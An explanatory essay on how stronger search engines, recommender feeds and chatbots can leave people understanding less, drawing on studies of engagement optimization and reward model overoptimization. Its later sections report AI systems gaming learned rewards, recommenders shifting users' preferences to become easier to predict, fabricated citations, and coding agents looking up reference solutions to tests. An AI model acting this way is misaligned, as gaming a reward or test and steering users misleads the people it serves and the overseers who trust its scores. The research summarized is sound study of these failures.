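# When More Powerful Information Systems Leave People Understanding Less

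## How an information system can help or harm understanding

An information system, such as a search engine, social media feed or AI chatbot, selects, ranks, summarizes or generates information for people. People mostly use these systems hoping to know more, but several writers have argued that the systems can leave them understanding less, and that improving the systems can make the problem worse. In this debate, understanding something means having true beliefs about it, knowing how far to trust those beliefs, and being able to check and use them.

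Web search is a well-measured example of a tool that leaves some users more confused. In *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) asked Americans to judge recent news articles, some with the help of a search engine and some without. One false or misleading article claimed that the United States faced an "engineered famine" because of COVID lockdowns and vaccine mandates. Among the Google queries participants used to check it, none that included "famine" without "engineered" returned an unreliable site, but 63% of those for "engineered famine" returned at least one. Reliable outlets are unlikely to use that phrase, so readers who copied it from the article to check the claim risked finding sites that agreed with it.

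Across five experiments, searching raised belief in false news. In the first, encouraging people to search made them 5.7 percentage points more likely to rate a false or misleading article as true, a relative rise of 19%. In the second, people judged an article, searched, and judged it again. Of those who had correctly called a false article false, 17.6% switched to true, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly called it true switched the other way. Searching also helped people in the first experiment, making them 7.2 points more likely to accept true articles. Its main effect there seems to have been to make people readier to believe whatever they looked up.

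These experiments are consistent with the ordinary expectation that better tools leave people better informed. False belief rose among people whose search results included a fair share of unreliable sites, but not among people who saw only very reliable ones. This comparison does not establish cause, since people's own queries shaped their results, but a more accurate search engine would plausibly have misled fewer of them. A more surprising claim is that some harm grows as the tool gets better.

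### Reversal

Let U be people's understanding and P the power of the system. In the healthy case, U rises with P (dU/dP > 0). A reversal occurs when a further increase in P lowers U (dU/dP < 0).

Reversal is defined by whether understanding falls as a system becomes more powerful, not by how well informed people are overall. A system in reversal may still leave people far better informed than they would be without it. Another system may leave people worse informed than no system at all, as Google did for some readers of false articles, even if each improvement reduces the harm. Engineers should therefore keep working on a bad system that is improving, and be cautious about strengthening a good one once more power starts to reduce understanding.

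It also helps to separate three patterns of harm, because evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

Sometimes harm grows in proportion to use. If every search on a false headline carries the same small chance of creating a false belief, then twice as many searches create twice as many false beliefs, and U falls in a straight line as use spreads. The tool is harmful for that purpose from the first search, rather than becoming harmful as use grows, and repairing it would remove the harm.

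More power may also improve understanding only up to a threshold, then reduce it. Suppose understanding U depends on a system's power P as U = 4P − P², in arbitrary units. U rises until P = 2, then falls, returning to its starting value at P = 4. Between 2 and 4, people understand more with the system than without it, but each upgrade reduces their understanding. A study that compares users with non-users will find a benefit throughout that range and miss the decline. To detect it, researchers have to compare a stronger version with a weaker one.

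In the remaining pattern, the system helps on average, but its failures become rarer and worse. Suppose a correct answer adds 1 unit of understanding. An old system errs 10% of the time, and each error removes 2 units. A new one errs 1% of the time, and each error removes 20. The average rises from 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 to 0.99 − 0.2 = 0.79, but anyone who meets an error loses ten times as much. The average would fall only if each new error removed more than 29 units. Errors might well do more harm as they become rarer, because people stop guarding against them or because a great many people rely on the same answer at once.

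### Four meanings of power

So far, P has stood for "power" in general, but power can mean four things. Accuracy is how often the system's output is correct. Strength of optimization is how effectively the system increases the quantity its designers chose. Convincingness is how readily people accept its output. Reach is how many people and sources depend on it. A system can easily gain one of these without the others. A feed that gets better at predicting clicks has gained strength of optimization, but its contents may be no more accurate. When a phone maker installs a search engine as the default, the engine immediately gains reach without any change to its software.

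Two people can therefore agree on every fact about the next chatbot and still disagree about whether it will leave the public better informed. If the current version gives 100 wrong answers out of 1,000 and readers catch half of the errors, 50 false beliefs remain. If the next version gives only 60 wrong answers but sounds so assured that readers catch just 6, 54 remain. Someone who takes "more powerful" to mean more accurate will say that more power helps, while someone who takes it to mean more convincing will say that it hurts. Each is right about the kind of power they have in mind. Upgrades usually change several kinds of power at once. The net effect on U is the sum of effects that may have opposite signs, so the question of whether "more powerful AI" in general helps understanding has no definite answer.

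A system's accuracy alone does not determine what people learn from it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 British adults medical scenarios written by doctors and asked them to name relevant conditions and choose a level of care. Some participants consulted one of three large language models, the text generators behind chatbots. The rest, the control group, used whatever they would normally use at home, in most cases a search engine or a trusted health website. On their own, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Participants who consulted the models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and the control group did better. The groups did not differ significantly on the level of care.

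Some of the loss came from what users told the models, and some from what they took from the replies. In 16 of 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's opening message left out needed information. The models then offered an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, of which only about a third were correct, and users were hardly better than chance at picking the right ones. The models date from 2024, and much stronger ones have replaced them. Bean and colleagues leave open whether higher scores on medical tests would carry over to real users. Their experiment does not demonstrate a reversal, because it tested three rival models rather than a weaker and a stronger version of one system. It does establish that a system's accuracy and its users' understanding need to be measured separately.

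### How feeds and chatbots produce what people see

A recommender system chooses and orders items for each user, usually by predicting what that user will do. A fast filter first picks some hundreds of candidates from a stock of perhaps millions of posts or videos. For each candidate, a model then estimates the chance of different kinds of engagement, such as clicking on it, watching it through or replying to it. The system multiplies each estimate by a weight that the company has set, adds the results and sorts the candidates by their totals. If a click counts 1 and a reply counts 10, a post with a 20% chance of a click and a 1% chance of a reply scores 0.3. A post with a 10% chance of a click and a 5% chance of a reply scores 0.6, so it ranks higher. The system records what the user does next and uses those records to train the next round of predictions. The score does not include whether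 the user understood the post unless someone adds a measure of understanding.

As Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) describe in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, the model underlying a chatbot breaks an enormous body of human writing into words and estimates how probable different sequences are. To answer a question, it computes probabilities for the next word or fragment, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Post-training adjusts the model, often using people's comparisons or scores of its answers, to favour the kind of answer raters like. Some chatbots also search the web and add what they find to the text that the model continues. Farrell and colleagues regard the result as a "lossy" summary of human culture, meaning that it drops detail that cannot be recovered from the summary. They liken it to a market price, or to the categories that states use, in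 the anthropologist James Scott's account, to make complicated societies legible to officials. They expect such models to be most accurate on matters common in the training data and least accurate on rare or new ones.

### Simon and Illich

Herbert Simon's *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World* (1971), a talk about computers and offices, addressed the problem of information that fails to inform before the web existed. Simon argued that information consumes the attention of whoever receives it, so an abundance of information makes attention scarce. He concluded that a new computer or department relieves the rest of the organization only if it absorbs more information "previously received by others than it produces", a test reproduced in *Information and Attention*, a commentary on the talk.

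The words "previously received by others" matter because a system reduces reading only when it replaces material that people used to read. If a minister reads 200 pages of dispatches a day, and a new system takes in all 200 and returns a digest of 20, the minister saves 180 pages of reading. If the system instead processes 1,000 pages of foreign newspapers that nobody in the ministry used to open, and returns 60, it has condensed its material by 94%, but the minister has 260 pages to read instead of 200. The number of recipients also matters. If the original 20-page digest goes to fifteen officials, and only the minister used to read the dispatches, the ministry's total reading rises from 200 pages to 300.

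*Useful thoughts on attention and information overload from 1971* (Caulfield, 2018) quotes Simon's story of a real foreign office whose teletypes fell behind whenever a lot was happening in the world. The office replaced them with much faster line printers, apparently without asking whether the people receiving the messages could read any faster.

Simon's condition concerns attention, not truth, so a one-page digest that is entirely wrong can meet it. Martin Shubik, an economist who responded to the talk, came closer to the question of understanding. He said that full financial accounts do not protect the average stockholder, because a swindler can bury the unwary in details and footnotes that they cannot follow. Every figure in those accounts could be accurate. Simon was fairly relaxed in the passages that appear in Conversable Economist's *Economics of information overload* (2015), where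 he trusts common sense and recalls his father's rule never to sign anything in the presence of a salesman. The rule is good because it gives people time to find flaws in the argument, but it only works for those who can tell that someone is selling to them.

The social critic Ivan Illich (1973), in *Tools for Conviviality*, came much closer to describing a reversal. He wrote that an enterprise that grows beyond a certain point "first frustrates the end for which it was originally designed" and then threatens society at large. His main example was medicine, which in his telling crossed two watersheds. Around 1913 a patient began to have a better than even chance of receiving effective treatment from a trained doctor. By the mid-1950s the profession was itself causing illness, through drug-resistant microbes, prenatal X-rays and a population that could no longer look after itself. Transport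 followed the same course. Cars saved time until towns and working lives spread out around them, and then society as a whole spent more time on traffic than it saved. C4SS's *The Thought of Ivan Illich*, a libertarian analysis of his work, quotes his name for this outcome, "paradoxical counterproductivity".

Illich applied the point to information too. He mentioned a magazine editor who blamed most present problems on people applying new knowledge badly, and who concluded that the only remedy was more knowledge. Illich saw this as an attempt to solve a crisis by escalation.

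Medicine is a doubtful example for Illich's argument, because life expectancy in rich countries kept rising long after the 1950s. His claim is also hard to refute, because he didn't say how to locate a threshold and held that society has no quantitative standard for adding up the losses. But one part of it is testable. Illich thought that an institution past the second watershed keeps reporting progress against landmarks it has set for itself. If the same happened to an information system, its own figures would rise while its users' understanding fell, and only a separate measurement of understanding would reveal the decline.

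### What to measure

In *Epistemic Injustice and Data Science Technologies*, Symons and Alvarado (2022) describe epistemic harm as damage to a person's standing as a knower or credibility as a source of testimony. More broadly, it is damage to people's ability to know, judge or be believed, whether or not other damage follows. Their examples include a borrower who cannot understand a decision about her credit and a prisoner who struggles to appeal an automated parole decision because the system is opaque. Both people have lost something even if the decisions were correct. Symons and Alvarado reserve the term "injustice" for cases where someone's standing wrongly suffers because of a marginal or subordinate social position. They accept that a person may reasonably judge an epistemic harm worth bearing for other benefits, but argue that people cannot weigh a loss they have not noticed.

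False belief, misplaced confidence and lost ability to check need separate measures because one can improve while another worsens. Suppose a chatbot answers 80 questions in 100 correctly and its users believe each answer with 80% confidence. A new version answers 90 correctly, and users now believe each answer with 99% confidence. False answers have halved, from 20 to 10, but confidence, which used to match accuracy, now exceeds it by nine percentage points. A researcher who measured only one of these changes would miss either the drop in errors or the new overconfidence. A feeling of clarity can widen the gap between confidence and accuracy by making users more certain without adding to their knowledge.

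Neither figure would show that people had lost the ability to check their beliefs. A person may hold a true belief with the right level of confidence and still not know how to check whether it is true a year later. A quiz will not reveal this while the tool is available and correct, so a researcher has to take the tool away, or plant an error and see who finds it.

Part of this ability depends on what the system lets people do. Amico-Korby, Harrell and Danks (2024) argue in *Environmental epistemology* that one can evaluate an information environment without first examining the beliefs of the particular people in it. A house without a bathroom is a bad house whoever lives there, and even if it is empty. On their account, an environment's quality still depends on how it affects the kind of people likely to use it. By that standard, an inspector could fault a chatbot that gives no sources,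 or a scoring system that allows no appeal, without first finding false beliefs among its users.

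## The view that the system optimizes the wrong thing

Companies can't easily measure whether a feed or chatbot has left its users understanding more, so they optimize a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want, such as clicks, viewing time or raters' scores. Raising the proxy usually serves the real aim at first, which is why they chose it. The worry is that once a system gets very good at raising the proxy, optimizing it further harms the real aim.

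Economists call a version of this Goodhart's law: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. The law alone does not imply a reversal, because pursuing a bad measure can bring smaller and smaller benefits without doing harm. Anyone arguing for a reversal has to explain why people end up with less of what they wanted. They also have to answer the objection that bad feeds come from greedy companies, and that a company with better motives would build a better feed.

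### A well-meaning platform

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a platform that has no motive except to make its users happy, but cannot observe happiness and has to infer it from behaviour. The paper compares the platform to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest eats those chips too, despite having hoped that somebody would take the bowl away.

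The user in the model has a reflective self and an impulsive self, and looks at items one at a time. Each item is worth v on average to the reflective self while it is interested, and nothing once it loses interest. After each item, the interest survives with probability q. Looking at an item also means giving up whatever else the user would have been doing, which is worth 1. Each item has a probability p, which Kleinberg and colleagues call the "moreishness" of the content, of tempting the impulsive self. When that happens, the user goes straight to the next item without considering whether to leave. The reflective self can end the session only after an item that doesn't tempt the impulsive self. It also decides whether to open the app, knowing how the impulsive self will behave.

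A session therefore has two stretches. Interest lasts for 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each of them brings a net gain of v − 1. After that, the user stays until an item fails to catch the impulsive self. The chance of at least one unwanted item is p, the chance of at least two is p², and so on. These add up to an average of p/(1 − p) unwanted items, each a loss of 1. So:

Net utility = (v − 1)/(1 − q) − p/(1 − p)

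Session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Unwanted items lower the user's utility by as much as they lengthen the session, but the platform observes only the session. If v = 2 and q = 0.8, interest lasts five items and brings a net gain of 5.

| Moreishness (p) | Expected session (items) | Net utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 14, if the user came | −4 |

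At p = 0.9, a visit would lower the user's utility by 4. The reflective self foresees this and never opens the app, so the 14-item session does not happen and the platform records no engagement. (This is why the paper's equation sets utility to zero whenever the formula gives a negative number.) The longest session the user will accept is 10 items, which gives them zero utility. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in general, when moreishness is the only thing a platform can vary, the feed that maximizes engagement leaves the user no better off than if the platform did not exist. Each change seems to work for the platform until the user abruptly quits.

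A platform affects p only through the content it chooses, and a stronger optimizer is better at finding content that lengthens sessions. Suppose science videos catch the impulsive self 40% of the time and celebrity gossip 90% of the time, and the two are otherwise alike. In this model a mixed feed behaves like the weighted average of its content, so a feed with 20% gossip has p = 0.5 and one with 80% gossip has p = 0.8. A crude system might never move beyond the 20% feed. A better one tries thousands of mixtures, finds that sessions grow by half as the share of gossip rises to 80%, and settles on that feed, which is worse for the user.

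Sessions would also have grown, and the user would have been happier, if the new content had held the reflective self's interest for longer (a higher q). It is impossible to tell these cases apart from session length alone. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that even a browser plug-in that re-ranked a feed for the user's benefit would have to guess which case applied if it used the same record of behaviour.

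This is a reversal in welfare rather than understanding. Between p = 0 and p = 5/6, each increase in p leaves the user worse off, though still better off than with no platform. Utility never falls below zero because the reflective self forecasts correctly and can refuse to visit. That protection weakens if people underestimate how long they will stay, or if they reach videos through friends' links on other sites, since they never chose to visit.

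### From welfare to understanding

Someone who watches cooking videos for an hour longer than they meant to has lost an hour, but has not necessarily come to believe anything false. The argument needs further premises to show that a system that makes people worse off also makes them understand less.

The formula still applies if v and the outside cost are both measured in units of understanding. Suppose each interesting item teaches the user two things, and the same time with a good newspaper would have taught one. At p = 0.5 the user learns four more things in a session than they would have from the newspaper, and at p = 0.8 only one more. But if the user would have spent the time washing up, they learn ten things at either value of p, and the unwanted items do not reduce their understanding. Overuse harms understanding only when it displaces something more informative or when the unwanted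 items are misleading.

Shifting the focus to understanding also removes a safeguard. Users come back according to how much they value the visit, so in the original model they leave before the platform makes them worse off. Nothing similar protects their understanding, because people may enjoy a feed, and on reflection be glad of it, while it makes them steadily less well informed.

Raghavan (2022), in a plain-language summary that shares the paper's title, gives an example that bears more directly on understanding. A person looking for a tutorial finds one short, clear video, learns what they need and leaves. With a series of confusing videos instead, they watch for longer and get less out of it. In the model, a single video worth 6 brings a net gain of 5, while five videos worth 1.6 each bring a net gain of 3, with five times the viewing. Maximizing engagement therefore favors the worse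 tutorial even for a patient user who wants to learn, since p, and with it the role of the impulsive self, can be zero in both cases.

### Goals that the score leaves out

Adding more terms to the score may not be enough if it still leaves out something people care about, as *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) explains.

One example is a recommender system whose total value is the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Because attention and screen space are limited, the squares of the four numbers cannot add up to more than 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the score, because well-being is extremely hard to measure and diversity also takes some effort to measure.

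Suppose the feed starts with 1 for each scored attribute and 7 for each of the others, and nothing can fall below 0. Total value is 16. If the system trades evenly, it reaches a point where all four attributes are at 5 and total value is 20, the highest possible. But the score there is only 10 and can still rise, so the system continues until each scored attribute is at about 7.1 and diversity and well-being are at 0. The score and total value are then both about 14.1, so total value is lower than the initial 16.

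A system can reduce diversity or well-being without being designed to, because its score omits them. As long as an omitted attribute is above its minimum, the system can give up a little of it for a little more of something the score counts. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if optimization of a fixed, incomplete score converges, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. This may be tolerable if that value isn't very bad. They also give conditions under which total value falls without limit. Roughly, increasing any attribute must eventually become impossible or require giving up more than the increase is worth, and some omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough.

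Understanding could plausibly be the omitted attribute. The argument is weakest where it assumes that every attribute competes for the same limited resources. A gripping rumour and a dull correction do compete for space on the screen, but some accurate stories are as gripping as rumours, and a system that found more of them could raise engagement and understanding together. The theorems also concern a score that nobody revises. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that regular revision can keep total value rising, provided the system wastes nothing and changes things slowly enough for people to react. Stronger optimization makes the speed condition harder to meet.

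A score can also fail by including too much. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that even slightly rewarding something that is useful only as a means to a goal can have severe effects. Imagine a chatbot tutor that earns 100 points when a student solves a problem, after which the student goes away for 1,000 turns, so the tutor averages about 0.1 points a turn. Its designers also award 1 point for each question the student asks, since asking questions helps people learn. The tutor now earns about ten times as much per turn if it keeps the student asking questions and never lets them reach the solution.

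### Pushing a learned reward too far

Chatbots raise the same problem in a form researchers can measure. In a common kind of post-training, developers collect people's comparisons of answers and train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. They then optimize the chatbot to score well on the reward model, which is a learned proxy for people's preferences and makes mistakes.

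Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as developers optimize harder against such a proxy. Human judgments were too expensive to collect at the scale they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They called its scores "gold" and used its choices to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, as proxies. Then they optimized a language model against these proxies in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, training adjusts the model itself to produce answers that score well.

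With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell as optimization against the proxy went on. Gao and colleagues plotted it against d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's output has moved from where it started. Two simple curves fitted the results:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here R is the gain in gold score, α reflects how fast quality improves at first, and β reflects how fast the proxy's errors reduce that improvement. Setting the slope to zero puts the best-of-n peak at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). The gain falls to zero at d = α/β, twice as far out. With α = 4 and β = 1, the best-of-n curve is the curve 4P − P² used earlier to illustrate a threshold. For reinforcement learning, the peak comes at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the gain disappears at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues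 settled on the best-of-n curve using up to 1,000 answers per question, and it then predicted results for up to 60,000.

Gao and colleagues think this fall happens mainly because optimization leads the model to produce kinds of answers on which the proxy has never been tested. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may learn that longer is better, and the chatbot will end up writing at lengths where this is false. Random error in the proxy would not produce the fall. If true quality and the proxy's error are independent, follow bell curves and vary equally, half of any gain in the proxy score is real, so quality keeps rising, only more slowly than the score.

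Errors can also undo the gains if they have heavy tails, meaning that enormous errors are not especially rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that if such errors are independent of true quality, and quality has sufficiently lighter tails, then selecting for ever higher scores eventually returns average quality to what it would have been with no selection. By then, most top-scoring answers have high scores because of enormous errors in the proxy. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), optimization can stay useful, become useless or become harmful, depending on the tails.

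Different kinds of power had different effects in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Larger reward models improved gold scores, as did more training comparisons beyond about 2,000. Making the proxy more accurate therefore helped, but optimizing harder against an unchanged proxy eventually hurt. A larger language model gained less from optimization but peaked at almost the same distance, so greater capability did not make the decline start earlier, though they tested only two sizes. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) tested nine flawed rewards in four simulated environments and found that, in some cases, behaviour changed suddenly as the agents became more capable.

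Gao and colleagues used models of the GPT-3 generation, and their judge was also a model. Later researchers have looked for the same pattern in other training methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning curve to methods that train on preferences directly, without a separate reward model, and found a good fit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) found the pattern in training against rubrics, which are lists of criteria for grading an answer. On health questions from outside the training data, the true score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and had fallen by step 600, while the proxy score kept climbing to 72%. A model trained on science questions fell 22 points from its peak.

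Sometimes optimizing a proxy doesn't help even early in training. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal reasoning model whose accuracy on one set of held-out questions was 50% after 15 steps of training, 44% after 30 and 33% after 45, while its proxy reward rose. On a larger set of 320 questions, the fully trained model got 141 wrong that it had answered correctly before training, and only 4 right that it had previously got wrong. Its answers had also become 86 words longer, with more citations and legal jargon. The paper's subtitle calls the behaviour "strategic abstention", so some of the new wrong answers may be failures to commit to an answer, which would mislead a reader less than confident errors.

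Optimizing a flawed proxy does not necessarily reduce true quality, though. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that scores every answer too high by the same amount. All its scores are wrong, but it still ranks answers correctly, so picking the top one does no harm, no matter how many answers there are. The paper also reports a theoretical analysis in which true quality can improve throughout, rise and then fall, decline immediately, or decline and then recover. The outcome depends on whether the proxy's errors favour the behaviour that optimization is finding.

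Developers can also replace the proxy as they go. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback slows the decline, but each round brings a smaller gain. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) objects that researchers have often taken the proxy as given, without asking how much optimization its training data can support. This seems the right question, because developers can move the turning point by collecting more judgments.

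All these results concern the quality of answers, but a better answer does not always leave its reader better informed, as Bean and colleagues' medical experiment showed. They also depend on treating the judges' verdicts as the truth. If people prefer answers that only appear to be right, even a perfect reward model will train the chatbot to produce them.

### Changing the user instead of the prediction

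The discussion so far has assumed that users' tastes stay fixed. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike observed in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (2020) that a system that has to predict clicks can improve either by making better predictions or by making its users easier to predict. Suppose half of an audience clicks on football and half on politics, and the system can't tell in advance who is who. If it always guesses football, it is right half the time. If the politics readers leave or take up football, the same guess is right more often, even though the system has learned nothing about anyone.

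A system can have the opportunity to make its audience more predictable without exploiting it. When training rewards each prediction separately, nothing links a recommendation to how predictable the audience later becomes. Krueger and colleagues built a toy news recommender to find out what would create that link. In the simulation, showing an article to one type of user increased that type's interest in the topic, and users with little interest in the top article became less likely to return. The researchers compared an ordinary learner with one under population-based training, which runs many copies of a system in parallel and regularly replaces the worst performers with copies of the best.

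Population-based training made the recommender more accurate than ordinary training did, and it also changed the users more, though accuracy was the measure of success for both. Users' interests moved faster and further, and the mix of users shifted sooner. The extra change appeared only above 60% accuracy. Below that, population-based training shifted users less than ordinary training did. It seems that only a fairly good predictor could become more accurate by changing users, as one would expect if this harm begins at a threshold of power. But Krueger and colleagues built the users' drift into the simulation, so the experiment can't show how easily real people drift.

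In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) used simulated users to compare a recommender that maximizes immediate engagement with one that uses reinforcement learning to maximize engagement over the whole series of recommendations. The users gradually adopted tastes that they expected the system to satisfy. Users with certain tastes chose more predictably, so the system could get more engagement from them.

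The long-horizon system scored higher on engagement than the short-sighted one, 7.49 to 5.71. Carroll and colleagues then scored the same recommendations by the preferences users had held at the start, and the long-horizon system scored lower, −0.08 to 1.99. It also scored lower, −1.09 to 2.01, by the preferences users would have developed if the recommendations had been random. The long-horizon system had shifted users toward preferences that were easy to satisfy, and a company that looked only at engagement would have recorded a 31% improvement.

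Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which reinforcement learning would act on this incentive, and they note that nobody had measured how much of this undesirable influence occurs in practice. A change in preferences also doesn't necessarily mean a loss of understanding. A good history teacher leaves pupils enjoying books they would once have refused to open, and would score badly if judged by the pupils' initial preferences. Krueger and colleagues likewise don't want to prevent changes that come from good arguments or evidence. The argument applies to understanding only if the users who are easier to predict are also worse informed, perhaps because they see a narrower range of topics. Repetition could also leave them worse informed, since exposure to a false story can make it seem more accurate.

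### When engagement and value rise together

An objection to this view is that people also spend longer with things that are good. Readers finish the books they learn from and return to the websites that answer their questions. If engagement mostly rises with value, a system that gets better at raising engagement will usually do people good.

Kleinberg and colleagues agree that this can happen and specify when. If content doesn't tempt the impulsive self, and the platform can only change it by making it both more valuable and interesting for longer, then maximizing engagement also maximizes utility. More generally, they prove that if the most engaging feed is worse for the user than the best available feed, it must either be more moreish or hold the reflective self's interest for longer while offering less per item, as the confusing tutorials do.

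They also bound how much utility the user can lose. Suppose p never exceeds 0.05, the average value per item always lies within 0.05 of 2, and a session on the best feed lasts five items. Then a user of a platform that maximizes engagement loses at most about 0.6 out of a utility of roughly 5. An encyclopedia or a library catalogue may well meet these conditions. If p can reach 0.8, the same bound allows a loss of 8.7, which is more than the user had to lose, so the bound is uninformative.

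Many feeds probably lie in between, because content that grabs people is often content they value. Suppose that value per item rises with moreishness, so that v = 2 + p, and q is still 0.8. As p increases from zero, the user's utility rises from 5 to a peak of about 6.5 at p = 0.55. Utility then falls, reaching zero at about p = 0.9, when sessions last 14 or 15 items. A company that started with a dull feed could collect years of accurate evidence that engagement and satisfaction rise together, but that evidence would not predict what happens after the peak.

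Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that platforms survey users after their sessions, but comparing the value of long and short sessions could mislead a platform about the effect of stronger optimization. In the original example, with v = 2, q = 0.8 and p = 0.5, sessions of one item are worth 1 on average, sessions of five items about 2.7 and sessions of ten items about 6.9. Long sessions are worth more because in most of them the user's interest happened to last. Yet raising p from 0.5 to 0.8 makes the average session longer and cuts its value from 4 to 1. To measure the effect of stronger optimization, a platform has to change the feed for some users and compare what they get from it with what the others get, as field experiments on ranking try to do. It should also count how many people visit, since longer sessions among fewer visitors suggest that the feed has become more moreish and less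 worth visiting.

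## The view that convincing answers escape checking

A platform's user surveys measure whether people feel better informed, which can differ from whether they are. Power here means convincingness, the ability to make people feel informed. If people also stop checking once they feel informed, a more convincing system could lead them to accept more errors even if it makes no more than before.

### Clarity as a signal to stop

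The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, in *The seductions of clarity*, starts from the fact that people have too little time to investigate everything that matters to them. In *Hostile Epistemology*, a 2022 address, he reports that in a single week he failed to look into his children's new vitamins, the background of a doctor he saw at a walk-in clinic, and whether his university's grading spreadsheet still calculated correctly. People therefore need a rule of thumb for when to stop investigating. Nguyen suggests that they often rely on the feeling of clarity that comes with understanding something, so they keep thinking while they are confused and move on once the matter feels clear.

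The rule works because the feeling often accompanies real understanding. Someone who understands a subject sees how its parts connect, explains new cases easily and can pass the explanation on. But the feeling has other causes. Psychologists have found that people are more likely to believe a statement if it is familiar or printed in a more legible font. A conspiracy theory produces a richer version of the feeling, because once someone accepts it, scattered events seem connected and each new one is easy to explain.

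An honest explanation also has to fit the facts, which are often untidy. Somebody who doesn't care about the facts can choose whatever explanation feels clearest. Nguyen adapted this point from his mother, who told him that fast food would always taste better than her cooking because its makers didn't have to make it nutritious. So, other things being equal, whatever feels clearest will end people's inquiries soonest, perhaps before they find its flaws.

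This can happen without anyone intending it. A junk-food company can try many recipes, keep whichever sells best, and end up exploiting people's taste for sugar and salt. Nguyen's main examples are conspiracy theories and the simple metrics that institutions use to judge themselves, but a developer who trains a chatbot on people's ratings similarly favors the kinds of answers people rate highly.

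People can replace a rule that has failed them, but the new rule is also a shortcut that somebody can exploit. Nguyen recommends suspicion of ideas that are too easy to accept, and he has come to distrust slick, over-produced talks. Other people have too, so now there are videos of someone speaking into a webcam in a basement. Similarly, when some food shoppers learned to look for whole grains, manufacturers added the minimum that would justify a label. When others learned to check whether sugar came early in the list of ingredients, manufacturers used several kinds of sugar, each in a small enough amount to come late. Nguyen concludes that there is no final, safe set of rules.

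An arms race can leave both sides about where they began, so people don't necessarily lose ground steadily. Nguyen presents his starting point as a hypothesis that needs more empirical work. The problem is much smaller where mistakes are obvious, as when a bridge built on a bad theory falls down. People with a bad theory of morality or society may never find out that it's wrong.

A result that Nguyen cites makes the argument harder to apply to chatbots. The psychologists Rolf Reber and Christian Unkelbach calculated that ease of understanding is a good guide to truth when people meet more true statements than false ones, and a better guide as the proportion of true ones rises. If a chatbot is right 95 times in 100, accepting its clear answers is a sensible habit, even though it means accepting the five wrong ones too.

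### Plausibility in place of evaluation

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) make a stronger claim about chatbots in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*. They coin "Epistemia" for a condition in which people rely on a text's plausibility instead of evaluating it. A search engine returns documents for the reader to compare, whereas a chatbot returns one finished answer, so the reader can have an answer without judging anything. They expect the danger to grow as chatbots improve, because people more easily mistake coherence for correctness when a system is more persuasive. They think the harm persists even when the answers are accurate, since people still skip the evaluation.

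Their argument rests on the premise that a language model produces true and false continuations by the same process, cannot test or withdraw a claim or recognize when it doesn't know something, and must always produce an answer. They argue that search and other tools only make the system "more convincing rather than more knowing".

This premise is plausible for a model that works from its training alone, but much less so for the systems of 2026 that search the web, cite pages and run code. When a system runs a program it has written, the result does not depend on how plausible the program looked. If the program fails, the error message is added to the text the model is continuing and changes what it is likely to write next. The model is still predicting text, but the whole system has a way to drop a false claim. Quattrociocchi and colleagues come close to conceding this when they accept that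 external mechanisms can keep a model's output tied to the facts.

Some models can also decline to answer. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) describes an experiment in which Ren and colleagues gave leading 2026 models hard science problems. Prompts that discouraged invalid shortcuts and allowed the models to abstain raised the abstention rate from 0% to 27.3%. The smaller models Naboulsi tested almost never abstained when allowed to.

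A system that has a way to check claims may not use it well. Naboulsi cites hallucination rates of 17% to 33%, published in 2025, for commercial legal research tools that search a case-law database before answering. Web access also lets a coding agent look up the reference solution to a test problem. In August 2026 the Artificial Analysis Coding Agent Index, which ranks such agents, began giving a score of zero to attempts in which an agent does this.

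Citations can make an answer look checked when it hasn't been. Naboulsi put 900 questions about case law, science and medicine to twelve versions of openly available models, some from before post-training and some after. Asking for citations sharply raised fabrication in the post-trained versions but not in the original ones, and the two effects differed by 47.8 percentage points. Asking for a longer answer had a smaller effect, so length alone doesn't explain the rise. Naboulsi also built a model that scored answers only on the surface features of their citations, not on whether the cited works existed. It gave the post-trained answers the higher score 86% of the time, because they cited more.

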